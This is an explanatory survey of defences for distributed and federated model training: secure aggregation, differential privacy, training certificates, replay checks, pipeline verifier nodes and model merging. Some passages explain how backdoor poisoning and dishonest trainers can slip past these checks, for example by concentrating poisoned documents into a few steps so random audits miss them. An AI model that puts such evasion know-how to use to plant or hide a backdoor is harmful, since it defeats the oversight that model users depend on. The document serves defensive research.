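Three contributors, A, B and C, have updates of 2, 3 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 5 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the mask to their update and the other subtracts it.

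| Contributor | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +5 +1 | 8 |
| B | 3 | −5 +2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −1 −2 | 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In general, if $x_i$ is contributor $i$'s update and $m_{ij}$ the mask shared by $i$ and $j$, contributor $i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ji}$$

The server receives 8, 0 and 1, and learns only that the updates add up to 9. If A's update had been 20 and B's −15, with a mask of −13 between them, the server would have received the same three numbers. In practice the masks come from a large range and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so each masked number looks random.

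Phones often lose their connection. If C drops out before sending anything, the server's total is 8, although A's and B's updates add up to 5. The extra 3 comes from the masks they share with C. To let the server remove it, contributors give one another pieces of their mask secrets in advance, and the server can rebuild C's masks with pieces from more than half of them. But if C was only slow, the server could then add the 3 to C's late message of 1 and learn C's update, 4. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore gave each contributor a second, private mask. The others will help the server remove either C's shared masks or C's private one, but never both.

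With about 1,000 phones and a million values per update, each phone sent 1.73 times as much data as it would have without masks. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which contributors share masks with only a few neighbours. This cuts the server's load from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ contributors.

### What the server can no longer do

The median of the three updates is 3, but the server receives only masked numbers, whose median of 1 is meaningless. If C sends 4,000 instead of 4, the masked number looks as random as before and the sum becomes 4,005. Krum, the trimmed mean and the RandEigen method of Lee and colleagues all need the individual updates. Testing the combined model may not help either, because the server does not necessarily have any data to test it on, as *SAFELearning* (2021) points out.

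Saving everything the server receives would not solve the attribution problem. If someone found a backdoor a year later, the saved 8, 0 and 1 would show who took part in the round but not their actual updates. A and B could reveal C's update by disclosing their own, since 9 − 2 − 3 = 4. In a round with thousands of phones, this would require every other participant to have kept their update and to report it truthfully. If A falsely claimed that its update was −3, C's would appear to be 9.

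Besides helping attackers, fake contributors can let a dishonest server use the same subtraction to spy on honest ones. The server fills a round with fake contributors whose updates it already knows, then subtracts those updates from the total to find the one real person's update. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review by Google researchers, calls defending against this an open problem.

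### Proving that a hidden update is small

A contributor can prove some facts about an update without revealing it. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) uses such proofs to stop contributors from sending enormous updates. Each contributor encrypts their update and sends a commitment to it, which is a sealed value they cannot change later. They also send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the encryption is correct and that the update's overall length and largest entry are within set limits, but reveals nothing else. The server removes anyone whose proof fails. A committee of 512 contributors, who hold pieces of the encryption keys, then helps the server decrypt the sum of the remaining updates.

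On an Apple M4 processor, a contributor took about 1.1 seconds to process an update with roughly 1,000 values and 15 seconds for one with 16,000, and sent 166 to 660 kilobytes. In simulations with 1,000 contributors, a whole round took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 seconds for the best earlier system with the same protection. At the same rate per value, a single update to a billion-weight model would take a contributor almost eleven days. Ma and colleagues say that large language models are out of scope.

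The proof limits the size of an update but not its direction. With a limit of 5, C could not send 4,000 but could send −5 with a valid proof. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates stopped nearly all attacks that relied on scaling up a malicious update. They acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks get past such limits. A backdoor that needs only a small change in each round is one of the harder attacks to stop.

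### Robust rules on hidden updates

Servers can also apply a robust rule to updates that nobody can read. With secret sharing, a contributor splits an update of 4 into random-looking parts, such as 11 and −7, and gives them to two servers that do not pool them. Each server can add up its own parts, so sums are easy, but comparisons are much harder. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that a program which stopped at the first digit where two numbers differ would reveal which digit it was. A private comparison therefore has to work through every digit, and finding a median takes many comparisons.

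*PRoVeFL* (2026) nevertheless reports running three robust rules on encrypted updates, including Krum and the trimmed mean. An image model with about 273,000 weights reached around 90% accuracy without attackers and did almost as well when 40% of contributors were malicious. The largest model tested had 818,000 weights, and Covenant-72B is about 88,000 times as large. These results measure overall accuracy, which a backdoor can leave intact.

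*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes a version of secure aggregation in which contributors hold shares of one another's updates. The server specifies which updates to combine, and an error-correcting code recovers the correct sum even if a limited number of contributors return false shares. The server's selection therefore shows whose updates were included, but a contributor it leaves out may be honest and have unusual data.

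Testing performance gives somewhat better evidence. In *SLVR* (2025), the servers first compare the length of each hidden update with a multiple of the median length. They then measure how the update changes the model's accuracy on other contributors' private data, without revealing the update or the test data to the servers. This test resembles Gauntlet's loss score and can miss backdoors for the same reason.

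Lesaignoux and colleagues deal with a dishonest server instead. Their server sees all the updates and removes those whose direction differs too much from the average. It then publishes a proof that it applied this rule correctly. The proofs took minutes to produce and check, and average accuracy fell by less than 4% under attack. Outsiders cannot see which contributors were excluded or how many, partly because this information would help attackers stay just inside the limit. As a result, honest contributors also cannot tell from the public record that the server is rejecting their work.

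### Smaller groups

A simpler compromise is to group contributors, as in the bucketing of Karimireddy and colleagues, but show the server only each group's sum. If 100 contributors form ten groups of ten, the server can compare the ten averages and take their median. This also saves computation, since there are 450 pairs of contributors to mask instead of 4,950.

But if ten of the 100 contributors are attackers and the groups are random, an average of six or seven groups will contain at least one attacker, so there is no longer the majority of clean groups that the median requires.

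Regrouping contributors every round makes an attacker easier to trace. If a lone attacker's group of ten stands out in one round, the other nine members are innocent suspects. Each has a one in eleven chance of sharing the attacker's group in the next round, so after two suspicious rounds an average of less than one innocent suspect remains. However, the server could use the same method to find out who keeps typing a rare word. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that a server can infer private data from the sums of many rounds unless the groups are chosen carefully.

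### Logs that open after a fault

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) proposes keeping contributors anonymous until they have broken the rules several times. Its example is a consortium whose members may not want others to know they took part in a particular round.

Each registered member holds an anonymous credential, which proves membership without revealing a name. In every round, the member splits an update between two servers and proves that the update is within a size limit. The member also attaches an encrypted tag and a pseudonym that changes every round. If the same pseudonym appears on two different submissions in a round, the servers exclude both. They add acceptable updates to the total and never decrypt the tags on those updates.

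If both servers reject an update as too large, or find a duplicate, they sign an entry in a public log. A tracing committee then decrypts the tag, which yields a permanent code but no name. The log records the number of faults for each code. Once that number reaches a limit fixed in advance, a second committee with different members can trace the code to an entry in the membership directory.

The conversion uses a secret number $u$ that belongs to the member and another, $\kappa$, that the second committee holds in pieces. The permanent code is $U = g^u$, where $g$ is public, and the directory lists the member under $J = K^u$, where $K = g^\kappa$. The second committee can go from one to the other because

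$$U^\kappa = g^{u\kappa} = K^u = J$$

In a toy version that uses remainders after division by 23, with $g = 5$, $u = 6$ and $\kappa = 15$, the code is 8 and the directory entry is 2. The real system uses a group too large for anyone to find the secrets by trial and error.

This part of the system needs little computation and added 1,248 bytes. Creating a submission took 2.11 milliseconds, checking one took 3.01, and each opening stage took less than 4.3. These figures exclude the size check itself. A consortium would also have to find two independent servers and two separate committees, and trust the servers to follow the rules, because nobody can use the log to repeat the private size check.

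The system allows for accidents, since one oversized update does not expose anybody. But it does not address harmful updates within the size limit, and the protocol never opens accepted updates. If someone discovers a backdoor after release, the log will contain nothing about whoever planted it, unless they also broke one of the two rules.

A consortium could instead keep a commitment to every update, like those in Armadillo, and ask contributors to open them after an incident. Contributors who had kept their updates and were willing to cooperate could then show exactly what they had sent. An investigator would still have to connect those updates to the model's behaviour.

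### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Hiding updates does not stop the finished model from revealing something about the people behind it. Differential privacy limits how much the model can depend on any one of them. The server shortens each update to a maximum length $C$, adds up the results and then adds random noise. Let $M$ be the training procedure, $D$ the data of all contributors and $D'$ the same data without one of them. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

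$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure.

$S$ could be the set of all models that recommend a certain company. Daly and colleagues report that Google trained more than thirty keyboard models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69, and $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$. At the lower end, $e^\varepsilon$ is 2.7. If training without a certain person had a 1% chance of producing a model in $S$, including them could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. At the upper end, $e^\varepsilon$ is about 880,000, so the guarantee allows one contributor to make the behaviour nearly certain. Their actual influence may be much smaller, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

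The guarantee also weakens quickly when contributors collude. With ten colluders, the factor of 2.7 becomes about 20,700. Limiting each identity's influence therefore does little against someone who can register many identities.

The same mathematics limits what an investigator can learn about a suspect from the model. Suppose the investigator knows that someone took part and wants to know whether their data were honest or poisoned. Changing one case into the other takes two steps, removing the honest data and adding the poisoned data, so the evidence can change the odds by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, ignoring $\delta$. This is 7.3 when $\varepsilon = 0.994$. If the investigator starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the data were poisoned, no test of the finished model can justify raising that above about 7%.

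This guarantee usefully protects innocent contributors, who can point out that their data could hardly have determined the result, but it protects a guilty contributor equally well. A saved copy of the contributor's update could be much stronger evidence, because the guarantee covers only what the training procedure releases. Secure aggregation prevents the server from having such a copy.

Differential privacy is also hard to combine with robust aggregation rules. If every update has length at most $C$, replacing one of $n$ contributors can move a plain average by at most $2C/n$. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that the same replacement can move Krum's result by as much as $2C$, and that the coordinate-wise median is no better in the worst case. With 100 contributors, hiding one person's influence could therefore take 100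 times as much noise with Krum as with a plain average. A simulation in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), with five attackers among 20 contributors, found that the benefit of the trimmed mean shrank as the noise increased.

### What real deployments keep

Google has used secure aggregation to train keyboard models and the Android feature that suggests which text to select. Bonawitz and colleagues described updates as "ephemeral", and Daly and colleagues list summing them in memory as one way to reduce what anyone can see. Google calculated the privacy guarantee for its keyboard models from the times at which rounds finished and a limit on how often a phone could take part. The calculation did not require a record of which phones took part in each round.

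Google has since moved keyboard training to a different system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones now upload encrypted training examples instead of updates. Training takes place in secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, releases the decryption keys only to programs that Google has listed in a public log.

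The new system collected 17.8 million uploads for a Japanese keyboard model in about six days and used all of them, while the old one had reached 8.5 million phones in 38 days. An English model achieved the same typing performance with a third of the privacy budget, a measure of how much the model can reveal about one phone. So far, the models have had at most 10 million weights.

Calculating the update in the enclave also limits the harm contributors can do. A hacked phone can still upload false examples, but it can no longer write the update. Outsiders can check what Google does with the data by reading the programs in the log, although enclaves have known security weaknesses. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) analyses a related design in which contributors audit the enclave's signed records, and warns that a malicious server could fill the audit with fake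 contributors.

The public log lists programs but does not record what any phone uploaded. Each upload can be processed only by the programs approved when the phone sent it, so an investigator could not later run a new program to search the uploads for poisoned examples. The keys also expire, after 30 days in one example, and then nobody can decrypt the uploads.

Google can still see which encrypted uploads each round of training uses. If a bad behaviour appeared between two saved versions of a model, Google could narrow the search to the uploads used in between. Daly and colleagues suggest hiding which uploads are used as well, because the same amount of noise would then give a stronger privacy guarantee.

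## Proving how a model was trained

A training certificate records the computation while training runs, so that an outsider can later check the trainer's claim that certain weights came from certain text by a certain method. This is a form of attestation, which loss-based scoring cannot provide. Secure aggregation, by contrast, protects contributors by leaving no record of what each of them sent.

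Checking a model's training by repeating it would take as much computation as the first run, and the check could fail even if everyone were honest, because processors round numbers differently. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a small part of the work, or to make the trainer prove all of it.

### An early method that failed

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea of saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training from some of these checkpoints and tests whether each result is close to the next checkpoint. The method relied on gradient descent being hard to run backwards, so someone who had stolen a finished model would supposedly need as much computation to fake its history as to train it honestly.

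Other researchers soon found ways to fake a proof with less computation. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on the original method, analysed its weaknesses in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed building a robust version as an unsolved problem.

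Two features of the method make cheating easier. The verifier has to accept results that are only close to its own, to allow for rounding, so slightly false results can pass. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde* that verifiers also repeated the segments with the largest changes in the weights, so a cheat could avoid being checked by keeping the false changes small. Newer methods choose the steps to check at random, after the trainer has committed to the results.

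### What a certificate contains

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents the most practical recent system for proving how a whole training run was carried out. Liu and Sharma designed it for machine-learning research, where one conference received 60,000 submissions this year and reviewers cannot repeat the training behind them. It also suits untrusted contributors, because they assume a malicious trainer who controls the training script, the data and the computer's memory.

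The certificate is a chain of records built from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone can compute it, but nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. The opening record holds hashes of the starting weights and of the update function, which is the program that turns the current weights and a batch of data into the next weights. It also holds a one-time number for that run. Each training step then adds:

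1. a hash of the batch of data, and fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state (the running averages that training carries from step to step) before the update
2. the same fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state after the update
3. a random draw that decides whether to check this step
4. the result of the check, if there is one.

Every record includes a digital signature and a hash of the previous record, so changing the record for step 500 would change the hash in step 501 and in every later record. Each signing key works only once and is hashed to generate the next, so a trainer who captured a key could not use it to rewrite earlier records.

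The fingerprint of the weights has to be small and quick to compute, since a model with 2 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes at full precision. Liu and Sharma multiply each row of weights by a few fixed vectors and hash the results. Suppose a row is (3, 6, 0) and the vector is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The product is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. Changing any single weight changes the product, but raising the first weight by 2 and lowering the second by 1 gives (5, 5, 0), whose product is also 5. With $l$ vectors, someone who wants to keep the fingerprint the same must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in any row they change. The more weights they alter, the easier the change is to find by checking weights at random.

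A second kind of data hash makes the record searchable. It covers every run of $L$ consecutive tokens, written as numbers $d_1, d_2, \dots$:

$$H = d_1 a^{L-1} + d_2 a^{L-2} + \dots + d_L \pmod p$$

In a toy version with $L = 3$, $a = 10$ and $p = 97$, the tokens 4, 1, 7 give 417, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 97. The next run, 1, 7, 2, leaves 75. To check whether the model trained on 1, 7, 2, a verifier computes 75 and looks for it in the record. The real $p$ is large enough to make accidental matches very rare.

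Verifiers can use this record to confirm that training included a passage, or that it excluded one, such as a question from a test later used to evaluate the model. Finding a passage in the record is simple. A passage's absence from the record proves that it was excluded from training only if the trainer used no unrecorded text, which the random checks are meant to establish.

### How much a random check catches

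The draw that decides whether to check a step takes place after the trainer has committed to the weights before and after that step. The draw also depends on secret material the trainer does not have, so the trainer cannot plan to cheat only on unchecked steps. If the draw selects a step, the system reruns the recorded update function on the recorded data. It compares the fingerprint of the resulting weights, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with what the trainer committed to.

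If the system checks each step with probability $p$, and a check always exposes a false step, then $k$ false steps all escape with probability

$$(1-p)^k$$

| False steps | Chance that all escape, 1% checked | Chance that all escape, 10% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 5% | practically zero |

In their tests, Liu and Sharma added, removed and replaced varying amounts of training text, then checked 1% of training steps. They caught attacks large enough to poison a model almost every time, in close agreement with the theory. An earlier statistical method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, which checks for signs that a model was recently trained on a given passage, could not reliably detect added text.

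However, these attacks were spread evenly over the run. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents to plant their backdoor. If a trainer secretly added one to each of 250 steps, the checks would catch the cheating 92% of the time. If batches were large enough for the trainer to put 125 in each of two steps, the checks would catch it only 2% of the time. A backdoor learned so quickly might fade as training continued, but the certificate would not show whether it had.

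About one run in 20 with 300 false steps gets a clean certificate, so a trainer who could abandon failed runs could keep restarting until one did. The one-time number prevents this, provided the verifier allows one attempt per number and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

The formal guarantee is weaker than the simple sum, because it also covers a trainer who edits the weights in a way that escapes the fingerprint and leaves the optimiser state correct. Only the comparison of a single random weight could then expose the edit. If $N$ is the number of weights and $G$ the smallest number that such an edit must alter, the chance of escaping in one step is at most about

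$$1 - p\,\frac{G}{N}$$

If every edit altered 1% of the weights, each false step would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being discovered, and 300 false steps would all go undetected 97% of the time. Training on undeclared text normally changes the optimiser state too, so the simple calculation is a fair guide to that kind of cheating. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model of 100 million weights without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint exposed every altered model they report.

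### What the system costs and whom it trusts

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest on two processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A 30-day run would take up to about 36 days. These figures come from set-ups in which the processors spend much of their time exchanging data, which gives the system time to do its extra copying.

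Much of this speed comes from running the checks on the trainer's own machine. The attestor, a small program that signs the records, is meant to stop the trainer from faking them. Its code is obfuscated, or scrambled so that whoever runs it cannot easily understand or copy it. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the trainer cannot forge the attestor's behaviour, extract its code or modify it without breaking the certificate. The attestor also shares a Python session with the trainer's software, and they call their protection against tampering there "best-effort".

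A trainer would have unlimited time to try to extract the attestor's keys, and one who succeeded could sign a valid-looking record of training that never happened. The verifier must also trust whoever issues the attestor. The design allows a cryptographic proof to replace the attestor, but Liu and Sharma used obfuscation because it is faster.

The system was tested with one trainer at a time. In a shared run, each contributor could certify its own steps, and someone would also have to certify the averaging. Every contributor would have to declare its update function in advance, whereas Gauntlet encouraged contributors to the Covenant models to adapt theirs.

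### Proofs that need no attestor

Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need for an attestor. In secure aggregation, they show that a single hidden update is within a size limit, but they can also cover the whole calculation behind an update. The trainer produces a proof that each step followed the declared method on the committed data, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the method itself is usually public because the checking procedure contains it.

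These proofs require a lot of computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that even the best techniques multiply the computation needed by at least 10,000. *zkDL* (2023), which introduced the first such proof for deep learning, took just under a second per update for about 10 million weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapter training the natural place to start, because it changes only the small adapter, not the base model.

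Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) describe a system for proving how a model was trained in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. The trainer first commits to the starting model, the training settings and a collection of examples, each labelled with its source, licence and category. The trainer commits to the examples using a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing every example, then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains. To show that one example belongs to a collection of a million, the trainer has to reveal only about 20 hashes.

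The proof for each training step shows that the batch came from the training collection and that the adapter changed according to the settings, within stated rounding limits. The system then folds the step proofs into one proof. The trainer can also prove that training stayed within a quota, such as one on medical examples, without revealing which examples it used.

Akgül and colleagues took 16.8 seconds to prove a training step for a smaller adapter and 31.2 seconds for a larger one. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. Checking the final proof took less than 200 milliseconds. But they never name the base model or give its size, and they list the wrong authors for some of the papers they cite, so their timings are weak evidence of how long proving would take for a large model.

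A clearer benchmark is VeriLoRA, which took about 250 seconds to prove one step of adapter training on a model with 13 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report this figure in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, where they review earlier work. They object that such systems prove a simplified version of the arithmetic instead of what the processor computed, and they propose a design for the largest training runs.

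In their design the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training step, and then publishes hashes of intermediate results as training proceeds. An auditor later picks a step and some entries in those results at random. The trainer runs the step again and proves that the chosen entries are correct. If 1% of a result's entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random entries miss them all is

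$$0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$$

If only 0.01% are wrong, the chance is 63%. The method is therefore much better at exposing a trainer who skipped the work than one who made a few careful changes.

The trainer could still invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place. To prevent this, the auditor attaches devices to the cables between machines and records hashes of the traffic. This works in a data centre but is hard to imagine among volunteers who own their connections. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list training across sites with different owners as an open problem.

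They estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. Nobody has built it. They say nobody has even proved the gradient calculation for a full language model in the arithmetic that processors actually use, and their first target is a model with a million weights.

Proving something about the trained model may take less computation than proving something about every training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close the model is to the best possible one for its data. Like other tests of loss, this would do little against backdoors.

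### Repeating the work and settling disputes

Training the model twice and comparing the results takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but it works only if honest runs produce matching results. Different graphics cards add long lists of numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the total depend on the order, so the same program gives slightly different weights on each card. For example, a processor that keeps three significant digits gets 1.00 if it adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, rounding each time, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first. Nous Research faced this problem in Psyche.

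Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, wrote a software library that fixes the order of every addition, so that honest machines get bit-for-bit identical results even on different hardware. Training a Llama model with about 1 billion weights took around 60% longer with the library. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a much smaller increase, 1.6–8.2%, for making results repeatable on a single type of processor with a model of 7 billion weights. Exact checks therefore slow training more in an open run that accepts any hardware.

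Once honest results match exactly, a referee with very little computing power can settle a disagreement. Suppose two trainers each carry out the same 10,000 steps and report different final weights. Both send hashes of 20 checkpoints, one for every 500 steps. If the first eight match and the ninth does not, the runs diverged between steps 4,000 and 4,500. The trainers repeat only that stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints, then a shorter stretch within it, until they find the first step on which they disagree. In total, each trainer repeats about 5% of the run.

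The trainers then compare hashes of each operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, to find the first one where their inputs matched but their outputs differed. The referee computes that single operation to see which trainer was wrong. This is strong evidence for accountability because it identifies the cheat and the exact operation, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

If at least one trainer is honest, the referee always reaches the correct result. But if both cheat in the same way, there is no dispute to settle. In a permissionless run, one person could register as both trainers, so the coordinator has to assign the repeated work unpredictably. The method also takes at least twice as much computation as training once, and about 3.2 times as much if both trainers take 60% longer. Arun and colleagues expect the total to stay below ten times as much.

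A mismatch can be an accident, because processors occasionally make silent errors, which corrupt a result without warning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that training a model with 405 billion weights would produce between a hundred and a thousand silent errors. A single one looks exactly like deliberate tampering, so a project that expelled contributors after one failed check would sometimes punish people whose chips were faulty. It would be fairer to repeat the step on another machine and look for a pattern of failures.

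### Trusting the chip

Secure hardware avoids both proofs and repeated work. The processor signs a statement of which program it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in. Google's keyboard training relies on this. The overhead is small. When Akgül and colleagues ran the code that selects training examples inside an enclave, training took 3–6% longer. But the signed statement covered only that code and its settings. The gradient calculations ran outside the enclave and needed a separate proof.

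Secure hardware requires the verifier to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone able to extract its keys. Only a few companies make suitable processors, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a serious weakness for agreements between rival states. They expect chips designed specifically for verification to take six to ten years.

Some researchers are trying to reduce this dependence. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines similar recordings with random checks, in which isolated computers repeat some of the recorded work. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until the technology matures. Both plans are better suited to a building that inspectors can visit than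 to hundreds of home computers.

### Checks between pipeline stages

In a pipeline run, errors carry forward from stage to stage, so an audit may come too late. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis, 2026) presents a faster but less exact check. Trusted verifier nodes between the stages inspect the activations and gradients that pass through. They don't repeat any of the work and can run on ordinary processors.

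For each stage, the node keeps a running average of what the workers send, much like the momentum in Karimireddy and colleagues' defence. The node measures how far each worker's output is from this average in four ways, and flags the output if any distance is unusually large compared with recent ones. A worker who goes far over the limit is banned immediately. Five smaller violations also lead to a ban, though a long run of clean steps cancels one violation. If a worker's output is bad, the later nodes stop judging that batch so that honest workers aren't blamed for bad input.

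The main tests used a 600-million-weight model, 128 workers and 16 stages, and a quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious. Without SENTINEL, the final loss rose from 3.82 to 11.76 when attackers sent zeros in place of activations. With SENTINEL, the loss was 3.81, and the system banned the attackers after about six or seven steps. But when attackers randomly flipped the signs of some gradient values, SENTINEL caught none of the attackers, and the loss ended between 3.94 and 3.99.

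The largest test used a model with 4 billion weights and 176 workers. SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. It was less fair to honest workers in one test with a 1.2-billion-weight model, where attackers sent old activations. It caught every attacker, but nearly two-thirds of the workers it flagged were honest.

Most workers in every stage must be honest, and Dolatabadi and colleagues calculated when random assignment makes this likely. With $p$ stages of $d$ workers each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ if the number of malicious workers $b$ satisfies

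$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}}$$

With 16 stages of 100 workers each, the limit is 528 malicious workers out of 1,600 for 95% confidence. With eight workers per stage, as in the main tests, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Small stages are risky because a few attackers can easily end up in the same stage. The system also needs a start-up period of about 1,000 steps with only honest workers, and honest machines for the first and last layers.

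SENTINEL protects training from disruption but doesn't certify what anyone computed. Its theorem bounds how much attackers who stay under the limit can affect how well training reduces the loss, and the bound is proportional to that limit. The bound doesn't cover other changes to the model, so a backdoor like the one Ersoy and colleagues planted could pass if the attacker's messages looked ordinary enough.

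| Method | Who or what must be trusted | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | The obfuscated attestor and its issuer | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2 billion weights |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Cryptography | 17–31 seconds of proving per step | Not stated |
| VeriLoRA | Cryptography | About 250 seconds for one step | 13 billion weights |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design | Cryptography and the auditor's network devices | Estimated at 2–10% of training | None yet |
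| Verde | At least one honest trainer | At least twice the computation | 1 billion weights |
| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer | 3–6% more time in one test | Not stated |
| SENTINEL | Verifier nodes and a majority in each stage | Small, as no work is repeated | 4 billion weights |

### Honest training on bad data

Suppose a coordinator's collection of text includes the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments, and every contributor trains on it exactly as instructed. The hashes match the data, every replayed step gives the right result and every zero-knowledge proof is valid, but the finished model has a backdoor. A model that flatters its users because the coordinator faithfully trained it on their ratings would also pass these checks.

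A trainer can also prove facts about the data, but these proofs depend on how each example is judged. Akgül and colleagues' quotas count labels, so a poisoned example labelled as general conversation counts as general conversation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flagged no more than a certain share of the data, though this proof would be only as reliable as the classifier.

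A backdoor can also enter through the starting weights. Liu and Sharma make no claims about these weights, because they want the system to work for fine-tuning. If someone downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it honestly, the certificate covers only the fine-tuning. Fingerprints of published weights may help establish where the base model came from, but they don't show how its maker trained it. A full account would need certificates going back to the random numbers the first model started from. Such a certificate could also block the undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in random numbers of this kind, by proving that the trainer took the numbers from a public source.

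Certificates can also help after something goes wrong. If investigators learn which passage planted a behaviour, they can search a Training Witnesses record for it and find the steps that used it. If the project also kept a list of who supplied each batch, they can trace the passage to a contributor. The search finds only exact matches of at least $L$ tokens, so the passage would be much harder to find if an attacker reworded every copy. A match also doesn't show that the passage caused the behaviour.

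A valid certificate can also clear a contributor of blame. If the coordinator assigned the text, the certificate shows that the contributor did only what it was told, and the coordinator then has to explain the choice of text. Certificates are much less useful in federated learning, where only the contributor has seen the data. A certificate can show that a hospital, for example, trained on the records it had committed to, but not that those records were genuine.

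## Merged models and the tracing of their ancestry

Merging involves no training, so a certificate made during training cannot cover it. Someone downloads a few published models, combines their weights with a short program and publishes the result. Nobody coordinates the contributors, who may not know their models are being used. If the merged model behaves badly, an investigator first has to find out which models went into it.

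### The arithmetic of a merge

Most merges combine models that different people have fine-tuned from the same base. The merge starts from the base weights and adds a share of what each fine-tuning changed:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the base weights, $\theta_k$ are the weights of model $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the share of that model's changes to add to the base. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in a medical model and 0.46 in a coding model. If both shares are 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.53. When the shares add up to one, as here, the merge is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models.

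The shared base matters because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that if two people train networks separately, the neuron in a given position may do unrelated jobs in the two models, and averaging them produces nonsense. Fine-tuning mostly leaves each neuron in its old role. For two trained models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, Song and Zheng give a limit on how much averaging can hurt:

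$$L\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

As before, $L$ is the loss and $C$ limits how sharply gradients can change. Models that are close together merge with little increase in loss, and doubling the distance between them quadruples the possible increase. But like the theorems on robust aggregation, this bound covers only loss, not rare behaviours such as refusing a certain kind of request.

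Plain averaging also dilutes what each model has learned. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy in *TIES-Merging*. Their method first keeps the largest changes in each model, typically the top 20%, and resets the others to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total.

Suppose three models change a weight by +0.5, −0.2 and −0.2. The plain average is about +0.03. Because the total is positive (+0.1), TIES drops both negative changes and uses +0.5, even though two of the three models lowered the weight. The median, which limits the influence of extreme updates, would have given −0.2. TIES therefore gives the most influence to the contributors who changed the weights most.

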